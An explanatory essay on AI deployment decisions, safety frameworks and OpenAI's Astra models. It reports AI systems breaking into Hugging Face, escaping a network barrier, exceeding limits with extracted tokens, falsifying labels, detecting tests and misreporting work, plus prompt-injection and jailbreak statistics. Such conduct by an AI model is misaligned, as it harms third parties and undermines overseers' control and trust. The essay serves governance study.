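# Who decides when an AI system is aligned enough to deploy

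## What is decided when an AI system is called aligned enough to deploy?

An AI system is aligned when it reliably acts as its developers and users intend, within the limits they set, even when nobody is watching or the situation is new. Developers train a system to behave this way and test whether it does before they deploy it, that is, before they let staff, customers or the public use it. Testing cannot show that a system will never misbehave, so every deployment depends on somebody's judgement that the risk remaining after training, testing and safeguards is acceptable.

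That judgement drew wide attention in 2026. In July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Over the next two months Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed break-ins by their own models during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and held back its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, later that month. Both are frontier models, among the most capable of their time. OpenAI published a long system card (a report on how it had tested the model) with GPT-6 Astra, and outsiders have argued over the card's contents since.

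### What tests can and cannot establish

A developer tests a system by running it in a sample of situations and counting the failures, hoping that the sample resembles the rest of the world. Even if the sample is perfect, a test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If a system fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n, so a clean record over n runs is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about 3/n. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Astra produce no false data labels in 20,000 runs of one task. At the same confidence level, the true failure rate on that task could still be as high as one in about 6,700 runs.

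Real samples are far from perfect. Those 20,000 runs all used prompts that explained the harm false labels would do. Without the explanation, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Results differed more between two tests of whether the model stays within the scope of a hacking exercise. In the first, OpenAI gave models very hard problems and planted a tempting shortcut in the surrounding test equipment. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported an overstepping rate of 0 per cent, against 48 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. The second, built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), simulated an exercise in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions, such as attacks on outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500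 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Six days after launch, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

Models that can recognise a test pose a deeper problem. Suppose one model always stays within its limits, while another does so only when it detects a test. The two behave identically on every test the second model detects, so the results of those tests can't change the odds of which model is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves this as a theorem for any finite set of behavioural tests. The theorem doesn't cover what researchers might learn from a model's internal workings, and the paper notes that elaborate tests can still make systems safer within the domains they cover.

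It is unclear how closely Astra fits the theorem's assumption. Apollo found that the model voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6 per cent at the highest. Because of this and the three-day testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment. In a different test, OpenAI excluded the runs in which either model had voiced such awareness, and Astra still misbehaved severely about 57 per cent less often than Sol. This only partly resolves the uncertainty, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

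### The five steps of a release decision

Anyone who releases a system on evidence of this kind takes five steps, even if nobody writes them down. They measure the system's behaviour, estimate the chance and size of harm, set a standard for release, judge whether the evidence meets it, and keep the power to withdraw the system.

OpenAI's largest measurement of Astra's behaviour used 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work. OpenAI replayed each conversation up to the final turn, let Astra and Sol each finish the job in a simulated workspace, and had an automated monitor grade the outcome for misalignment from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitor gave that grade to Astra on 34 tasks (0.063 per cent) and to Sol on 73 (0.135 per cent), and gave neither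 model a 4.

To turn a rate of flags into an estimate of harm, someone has to work out how often customers will put the system in comparable situations, how many bad actions other safeguards will catch, and how much harm the rest will do. OpenAI cautioned that its replay is a better guide to risk inside the company than outside it. Developers often avoid making this estimate by using capability thresholds, levels of ability beyond which they treat a model as too dangerous. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* describes the more direct alternative of stating how much risk would be too much. For example, a model must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a given number of percentage points. Such thresholds are more principled, but risk is harder to estimate than capability.

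The deployment bar is the highest level of residual risk at which a system may be released, plus the evidence required to show that the system meets it. Developers mostly set their own bars, in published documents called safety frameworks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the lack of consistent acceptance criteria among developers as an unsolved problem, since outsiders cannot easily compare what different companies consider acceptable.

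The next decision is whether the evidence meets the bar. In aviation and nuclear power, this judgement usually rests on a safety case, a structured argument from evidence to a conclusion about risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities emerge unpredictably as models grow. The executive who signs off may also be unable to check the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes questions for that executive, including how the decision would change if the technical team turned out not to have understood a residual risk either.

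Informed readers can disagree at this point. OpenAI's monitors read Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, and OpenAI found that this reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than in earlier models. OpenAI also found that Astra respected restrictions better than Sol, which made the company "confident in still deploying". *GPT-6 Astra*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treated some of the same improvements in behaviour as possible warning signs. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that at least one OpenAI employee shared this worry.

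The last step is keeping the power to withdraw the model. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model in training at OpenAI got through a misconfigured network barrier on 20 September, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control system that can cut off further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop command. No developer can do this with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, because customers run their own copies, so whoever approves the release has to get the earlier steps right the first time.

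Different authorities can take the five steps. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted a US bill that divides them, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes. Congress would set the standard by passing the law. An evaluator registered with the Department of Commerce would then examine a developer and its models and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The department would take the evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt the release.

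### Why the bar is a value judgement

Under the same draft, the government could block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Measurements can help forecast deaths, but they can't show whether the threshold should be 50 or 500, because that depends on how much harm people should accept, for what benefit, and who suffers it. AIGI (2025), a research group at Oxford, advises risk managers to consider benefits only once they understand the potential harms. This order helps keep enthusiasm for a product from influencing the estimate of harm, but someone must still decide how much benefit justifies how much harm.

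Suppose two reviewers both accept that Astra, with its 34 flags, takes a severe, unwanted action in 0.063 per cent of coding tasks. The first compares it with Sol, the product already in use, whose rate is about twice as high. She approves the release because every customer who switches is safer and every week of delay keeps the worse model in use. The second calculates that at a million tasks a day, Astra's rate means about 630 severe actions daily, some of them harming people who never chose the system. He refuses because he thinks that is too many, whatever the older model does. More testing would narrow the estimate but not resolve their disagreement, which is about whether a release should improve on the present or meet a fixed standard.

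The reviewers are hypothetical, and real disputes tend to mix disagreement about the bar with disagreement about the evidence. But developers face the same choice of baseline. A company may count only its marginal risk, the amount it adds to what its rivals would impose anyway. The forum essay *marginal risk is bs* objects that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one company's share should be a tenth to a third of the total. If the total were a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, each share would be about 1 to 3 per cent. A developer could accept its own share while the public, which bears the total, had good reason to refuse.

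In other dangerous industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, according to CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a think-tank study of nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation.

Value choices also enter steps that look purely technical. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) gives an example from tests of Astra's abilities. When a model refuses a dangerous task, the tester cannot tell whether it was unable or unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, choosing to risk overrating the model's abilities rather than missing one. Her second example is the decision to deploy Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor, with the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. She argues that better science alone would not settle what counts as harmful or as a good evaluation. Her third example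 is one of corporate discretion, in which Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI before release, and a few days later its chief executive promised to admit outside evaluators.

She accepts that all these choices may be defensible, but she objects that companies present them as technical matters, which leaves outsiders nothing to contest. She wants regulators to keep a public list of the points at which a developer must acknowledge making a choice. Her argument does not make the measurements arbitrary. Astra drew fewer severe flags than Sol under the same definition of "severe", although that definition depends on what a reasonable user would object to. But her argument does mean that a claim such as "we tested enough" includes a decision about when to stop testing. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) accordingly lists claims that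 an evaluation was sufficient as a separate category from claims about a model's abilities, its safeguards or the residual risk.

### Alignment failure and misuse

A deployed system can do harm in two ways. In an alignment failure, the system acts against its instructions or outside its limits. During OpenAI's replay, for example, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. In misuse, a person uses the system to cause harm, and the system may be doing exactly what that person wants.

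Misuse and loss of control call for different protections. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), ties misuse to the safeguards that developers put in place and how they test them. He ties loss of control to how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back. A filter that refuses criminals' requests does little to help when an honest user sets a legitimate task and the model takes a forbidden route to it.

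Some cases fall on both sides of the line. In several of the 2026 break-ins, people had asked the models to hack something, and the models hacked the wrong target. Meta blamed a misconfigured test that had given its model access to the internet. Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker against its own user. Using a set of 1,810 such attacks, the testing company Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time against Astra and 27.0 per cent of the time against Sol.

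The distinction between people misusing a model and a model overstepping on its own can determine whether anyone may legally intervene. If officials' powers cover only malicious use, they have no obvious ground for stopping a model that oversteps on its own. Anthropic's draft bill covers both, since it names loss of human control alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. California is relying on the courts, where its attorney general has sued OpenAI over what he counts as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

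### The candidates and the four tests

The developer, an independent assessor, a government, the organisation that uses the system and the people who bear the risk all have some claim to decide. They can be compared by what they know, what they stand to gain, whom they answer to and whether they can enforce their decision. What they know and what they stand to gain affect how likely they are to decide correctly. Whom they answer to affects their legitimacy, meaning their right to make a decision that binds others, which even the best-informed expert may lack.

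Developers know the most about their systems, but they also profit from releasing them quickly. Libnanews' *AI* raised this conflict in its account of AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's proposal for an international authority modelled on drug control. Commercial interest can also favour caution. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe called many of the companies' safety views genuine, but pointed to how exposed the companies are to cheaper rivals. A developer answers to its owners and to the law, and it can enforce its own verdict by not releasing a system.

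Independent assessors are bodies outside the developer that test a model or audit the developer's safety claims. They have less to gain from a launch than the developer does, but they usually see only what it shows them. In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations whose staff would work as assessors inside the company. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of them seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment (Rubio-Licht, *What AI labs' safety pledges still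 don't solve*, 2026), though its members would be the companies whose products it judged.

Governments can compel AI companies to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Office is weaker on knowledge because, as Martino Lena notes, it still relies in part on the companies' own criteria for what safety means.

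Operators, the organisations that use an AI system someone else developed, know their own work better than any developer does. They can decline a product but cannot stop other organisations from using it. Third parties, who neither built nor chose the system but can still be harmed by it, have no such choice. Hugging Face was in that position in July. Whether anyone may expose third parties to this risk without their consent is a moral question as well as a practical one. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have argued that society must decide how far AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that their proposal left open how to enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

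## How do developers decide whether to release their own models?

For now the developer decides, under a safety framework it wrote. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. At all three, staff measure what a model can do and argue that the safeguards are good enough, and somebody senior accepts or rejects the argument. The companies differ mainly in who can stop an executive who wants to release a model.

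### How companies came to set their own thresholds

Anthropic published the first developer framework for managing severe risks from AI models in September 2023, building on an idea from METR, a research group that tests AI models. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to name the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to publish a framework for staying below them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

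A few companies were already setting their own thresholds before the Seoul summit, which turned the practice into a joint promise but left each signatory to choose its own. A company could consult its home government about its thresholds but did not need its approval. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published frameworks, from companies including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own decisions.

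### From test results to a signature

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a review starts when a planned deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that no earlier review has addressed. This includes every new frontier model for outside customers, any much stronger agent for use only inside the company, and any major change to how an existing model is released, such as publishing its trained parameters. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which describes how severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each route to harm, how well those safeguards work, and what risk remains.

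Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the decision. The chief executive also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and may decide without the group's participation, so approval requires only one person's agreement. OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision if directors learn enough about it in time to step in.

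The framework does not name the team that writes the reports. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders cannot use the framework to determine which account is right, because OpenAI could move the work between teams without breaking any of the framework's rules.

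Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July), the company publishes its main review, called a Risk Report, every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models did. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. Internal experts draft the Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can proceed.

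These two officers send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, only after approving it themselves. The order changes if the case for going ahead rests largely on risks that rivals would create anyway. The board and the Trust must then both approve. Otherwise the policy gives the Trust no vote on a release. The Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its consent to the choice of reviewers. Anthropic added these two review powers in April 2026.

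Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a report when it covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge the conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see the report with only legally required deletions, and they may publish their disagreements. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving the report, but they cannot block a release, and the policy does not require Anthropic to wait for their comments before releasing the model.

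Google DeepMind requires a safety review when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, a defined ability that could lead to severe harm. Staff prepare safeguards and write a safety case, which "the appropriate corporate governance body" reviews. Google DeepMind (2025) committed to releasing the model for general use only if that body approves. In September 2025, the company extended these reviews to large rollouts inside Google of models that reach certain levels, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

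On paper, Google's reviewers have more power than OpenAI's advisory group because they can block a general release. How much more they have in practice depends on who appoints them and whether they are also responsible for the product's success. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis of the April 2026 revision, welcomed most of the changes but called the new governance section thin and found that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

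### Who can rewrite the framework

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and the chief executive or a delegate decides on them, as they do for releases. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, but the board must also approve them after consulting the Trust. Both companies publish a log of their changes.

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and two of them changed the threshold for automated AI research. A model now crosses it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The July revision clarified that it does not count if AI tools make progress much faster than it would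 otherwise be but other causes of slowdown cancel the gain. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of a runaway acceleration, and that steady progress is not a sign of one.

That reasoning is defensible, but the threshold also helps determine when outside review becomes compulsory, and Anthropic was revising it as its models came closer to it. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but conceded that ruling out a crossing now took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

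### The words for acceptable risk

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its framework doesn't specify how low the probability of such harm must be. Two members of the Safety Advisory Group could therefore agree on the odds and still disagree about whether they were low enough, and the framework would not settle which of them was right.

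OpenAI's document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers much smaller disasters, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It allows deployment when residual risk falls within "acceptable levels", after "appropriate safety margins". OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold partly through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". As a precaution, it has treated models as over a capability threshold when it could not show that they were under it.

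Google DeepMind's safety cases must show that severe risks "have been minimised to an acceptable level". The next revision (Google DeepMind, 2025) added "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" to its assessments. Reviewers must therefore decide explicitly whether the risk is acceptable rather than simply let a release through, but the wording still lets them choose what level is acceptable.

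Anthropic instead weighs risks against benefits. Its Risk Reports must explain whether the company believes the risks "are justified by corresponding benefits", so a fairly large risk could pass if Anthropic thought the model valuable enough. Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, which would require developers to make "a strong argument" that their models will not lead to catastrophe, but it does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally. It also accepts that developers may disagree widely about which arguments are good enough, and concludes in the same policy that third parties should probably decide this through regulation of all frontier developers.

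### Why misalignment is harder to write a rule for

The capability thresholds are much more concrete than the words for acceptable risk. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as High or Critical. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. People can argue over "many" and "hardened", but a team that watches a model break into a well-protected browser knows that it has that ability. Tests can't give the same certainty that a model has no tendency to misbehave, however many harmless runs they produce.

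OpenAI's framework deals with this by approaching misalignment through capability. It tracks three categories of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Misalignment is not one of them. A model that reaches High or Critical in any of the three needs a safeguards report on misalignment, and for each plausible way in which a misaligned model could cause severe harm, staff must establish at least one of five claims:

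- The model cannot carry out long tasks on its own.
- It applies human values in new situations and has shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming.
- It follows instructions reliably, and those instructions rule out severe harm.
- People and other AI systems would catch a harmful action in time.
- The model lacks the access it would need to do the harm.

Only the second and third claims are about alignment, so a model can pass without anyone showing that it is aligned if staff make a good enough case that monitoring or restricted access would contain it. That is a reasonable way to handle a property nobody can prove, but it makes safety depend more on the monitors, and "sufficiently minimal" has no numerical threshold either. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI describes its levels for loss of control as "exploratory", except those for self-improvement.

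The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credited the 2025 version with covering misaligned models inside the company, which the previous version had barely done. But it criticised the sections on safeguards for hardly mentioning how sure OpenAI must be that they work, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is of the text, and OpenAI's practice has since become stricter. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, though it did not specify how strong.

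Anthropic's policy shows the same contrast. For models that could help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic promises particular protections, including filters on the model's answers, vetting of users who need exemptions, and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. For models that might sabotage the company's work, it promises to describe their abilities and tendencies, how it monitors them, and the overall risk. It expects to make a strong argument that such sabotage will not happen, but gives no guarantee, because future models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

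Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also defines its misalignment levels by ability. One level covers stealth and situational awareness, which is roughly whether a model could hide what it is doing and understand its circumstances. A model without these skills would struggle to evade its overseers, whatever its inclinations. Reaching the level serves as a warning, but someone must still judge how the model is likely to use the skills.

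### Claude Mythos Preview: a refusal that no threshold required

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws, and withheld it from general release. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools.

Anthropic's policy did not require this decision. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but not hacking. A revision that took effect on 2 April had made explicit that the company may pause development or deployment even where the policy does not require it. The Mythos Preview decision is evidence that executives will sometimes be more cautious than their own rules, but it is weak evidence about the rules themselves, because they had no hacking threshold to stop different executives from releasing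 the same model.

The organisations with access could see what the model did with their own software. Everyone else had to rely on what Anthropic and the testers it admitted chose to publish. They could not run the model to check whether it was as dangerous as described or whether a restricted public version would have been safe.

### GPT-6 Astra: the first model rated Critical

OpenAI sells its most capable hacking model to the public, with restrictions. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. At that level, its Preparedness Framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework's 2025 version contains no such standard, and OpenAI wrote there that it expected to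 update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

OpenAI halted much of the work. Partly in response to the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy next, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Some training and testing of Astra continued in environments that met new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework.

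On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. The evidence included Astra's score of 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

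In the same post, OpenAI set out the safeguards needed at this level against both misuse and unauthorised action by the model, and concluded that Astra had them. To guard against criminal use, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden hacking requests and used separate filters to catch what the model let through. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests that used tricks to get round its training, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. To prevent unauthorised action, OpenAI relied on better alignment training and on monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop suspicious tasks. It limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders planned for later. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most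 powerful cyber tools* (2026).

In a single announcement two days before the launch, OpenAI described the Critical standard and declared that Astra met it. It had published many of the new security controls two weeks earlier. The delays were expensive, and monitoring alone added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. But nobody outside the company had a chance to argue about whether the standard was high enough before OpenAI applied it.

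Outsiders could check more here than with Mythos Preview. They could compare the announcements with the framework's text and, after the launch, use the public version. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute ran their own tests, with the limits described earlier. But outsiders could not check everything OpenAI based its decision on. On 1 September OpenAI reported that Sol, without its production safeguards, had pursued forbidden targets in 56 per cent of runs designed to elicit that behaviour. The launch page gave 48 per cent for what appears to be the same test, and outsiders would need OpenAI's data to explain the difference.

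It is also hard for outsiders to learn what OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends. OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where necessary. Its framework lets employees request a summary of the group's recommendations but gives the public no such right. If the group had objected to Astra and the chief executive had overruled it, the published documents would not necessarily show this.

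### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release stopped on alignment grounds

Later in September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, attributed the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a developer acting on misalignment, whereas the Mythos Preview decision was based on the risk of misuse.

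This does not show what standard OpenAI requires for release. The first Astra had also overstepped in some of the AI Security Institute's runs, and OpenAI released it. GPT-6.1 may have been markedly worse, or it may have been similar and OpenAI had become stricter after a summer of break-ins or had less faith in its monitors. To know which explanation is right, an outsider would need both models' results on the same tests and the highest failure rate OpenAI would have accepted. Outsiders cannot run the comparison themselves because GPT-6.1 was not released.

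On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Models should now work out what users, developers and OpenAI mean and value, not just follow instructions to the letter. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists adherence to such specifications among the safeguards that can support a claim of alignment, so the revision affects what future release reviews will measure. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text and that it is still exploring training methods to achieve this.

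## Can a company judge fairly whether its own system is safe enough?

A developer that holds back a model gives up sales, and most of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. This is a conflict of interest even if everyone at the company is honest, and simple arithmetic shows how much it can lower the company's safety standard for deployment.

### How the developer's bar differs from the public's

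Suppose a developer expects to gain G from releasing a system. With probability p, the system causes a serious failure that does total damage L, and the developer has to pay for a share s of that damage. The developer's expected profit from release is G − psL. If it cares only about money and treats a risk of loss as equal to its average cost, it releases the system whenever p is below G/(sL), because its expected profit is then positive.

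Someone deciding on everyone's behalf would count the whole loss, L, and the total benefit, B, which includes the developer's profit and what customers and others gain. If the loss has probability p, the expected net benefit is B − pL, so release is worthwhile only if p is below B/L.

Suppose releasing a system earns the developer $1 billion (G) and benefits everyone together, the developer included, by $3 billion (B). A failure would cause $100 billion in losses (L), of which the developer would pay 5 per cent (s), or $5 billion. The developer profits on average from releasing the system if the probability of failure is below 20 per cent, but everyone together benefits only if it is below 3 per cent. If the true probability is 10 per cent, a developer that estimates the risk correctly still expects to make $0.5 billion from release, while everyone together expects to lose $7 billion.

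The developer's bar is G/(sB) times the social bar, or about 6.7 times in this example. This ratio doesn't depend on L, so as long as s stays the same, a bigger possible disaster makes both bars stricter by the same factor.

Making the developer pay for all the damage would make it too cautious. With s = 1, its bar falls to 1 per cent, so it would not release a system with a 2 per cent chance of failure. It would expect to lose $1 billion by releasing the system, although everyone together would expect to gain $1 billion. The two bars are equal only when s equals G/B, here one third, so that the developer bears the same share of the harm as it captures of the benefit. A government could instead impose full liability and subsidise the benefits that go to others, but it would need a decent estimate of B to set the subsidy.

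The same gap affects how long a company tests. Suppose another month of testing would cut the chance of failure by one percentage point but forfeit a tenth of the benefits of release. The developer would save $0.05 billion in expected damages and lose $0.1 billion in profit, so it would skip the month, even though everyone together would avoid $1 billion in expected harm and lose only $0.3 billion in benefits. The developer would lose more by waiting if customers might sign with a rival in the meantime.

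All of this takes p as known, but the developer also estimates p. A team that wants to launch can settle one judgement call after another in its own favour until it estimates p at 2 per cent when the true figure is 10 per cent, and 2 per cent would pass even the social bar. Heavier liability gives a company a reason to estimate more carefully, but it doesn't provide an independent estimate.

### Knowledge, speed and reputation

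Some people think developers should decide anyway. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI czar in the Trump administration, argued in September 2026 that AI companies should manage safety risks themselves, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Developers know their systems best, can act within hours, and have a reputation to lose.

The Hugging Face break-in is a hard case for the argument that a company knows its own system best. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, assembled a timeline largely from OpenAI's disclosures. As early as May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents in separate test environments were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping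 it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the hacking tests three days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

The warning signs look clearer in hindsight than they did in June, and an outside body would probably have seen even less than the developer did. But what the developer knows is only useful if it reaches someone who understands it and has the authority to stop the work. In this case, the harm happened during testing, before there was a release to approve.

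There is more evidence that a company can act quickly, though it can release a model as quickly as it can stop one. OpenAI paused training within weeks of the break-in and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without a hearing or a court order. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had become less "lazy" when it met obstacles, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority or on telling users accurately what it had done. An outsider would have needed time to get access before noticing that trade-off.

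The formula can also include reputation. If a failure would cost the developer $20 billion in lost customers on top of the $5 billion in damages, its bar drops from 20 per cent to 1/25, or 4 per cent, close to the social bar. It is hard to tell whether reputation is why OpenAI became more cautious, because concern for the public would have led it to do much the same. Fortune (2026) reported that the company told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had underlined the urgency. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) noted that the company announced the GPT-6.1 delay the day before AI executives, under pressure to be more accountable, were due to meet President Trump.

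Harm to a company's reputation also depends on outsiders finding out what happened and who caused it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its models were involved. If a model made thousands of small frauds slightly easier, victims might never trace the damage to its maker, and the maker's reputation would not suffer.

### Reports of pressure on testing and review

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called this "reckless" and thought the company should be getting more cautious, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Sources attributed the change to a wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.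 OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its evaluations more efficient.

Automated tests get through more cases in a day, but they help less when experts need time to notice something nobody thought to test for. Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, which is one reason it drew no firm conclusion about the model.

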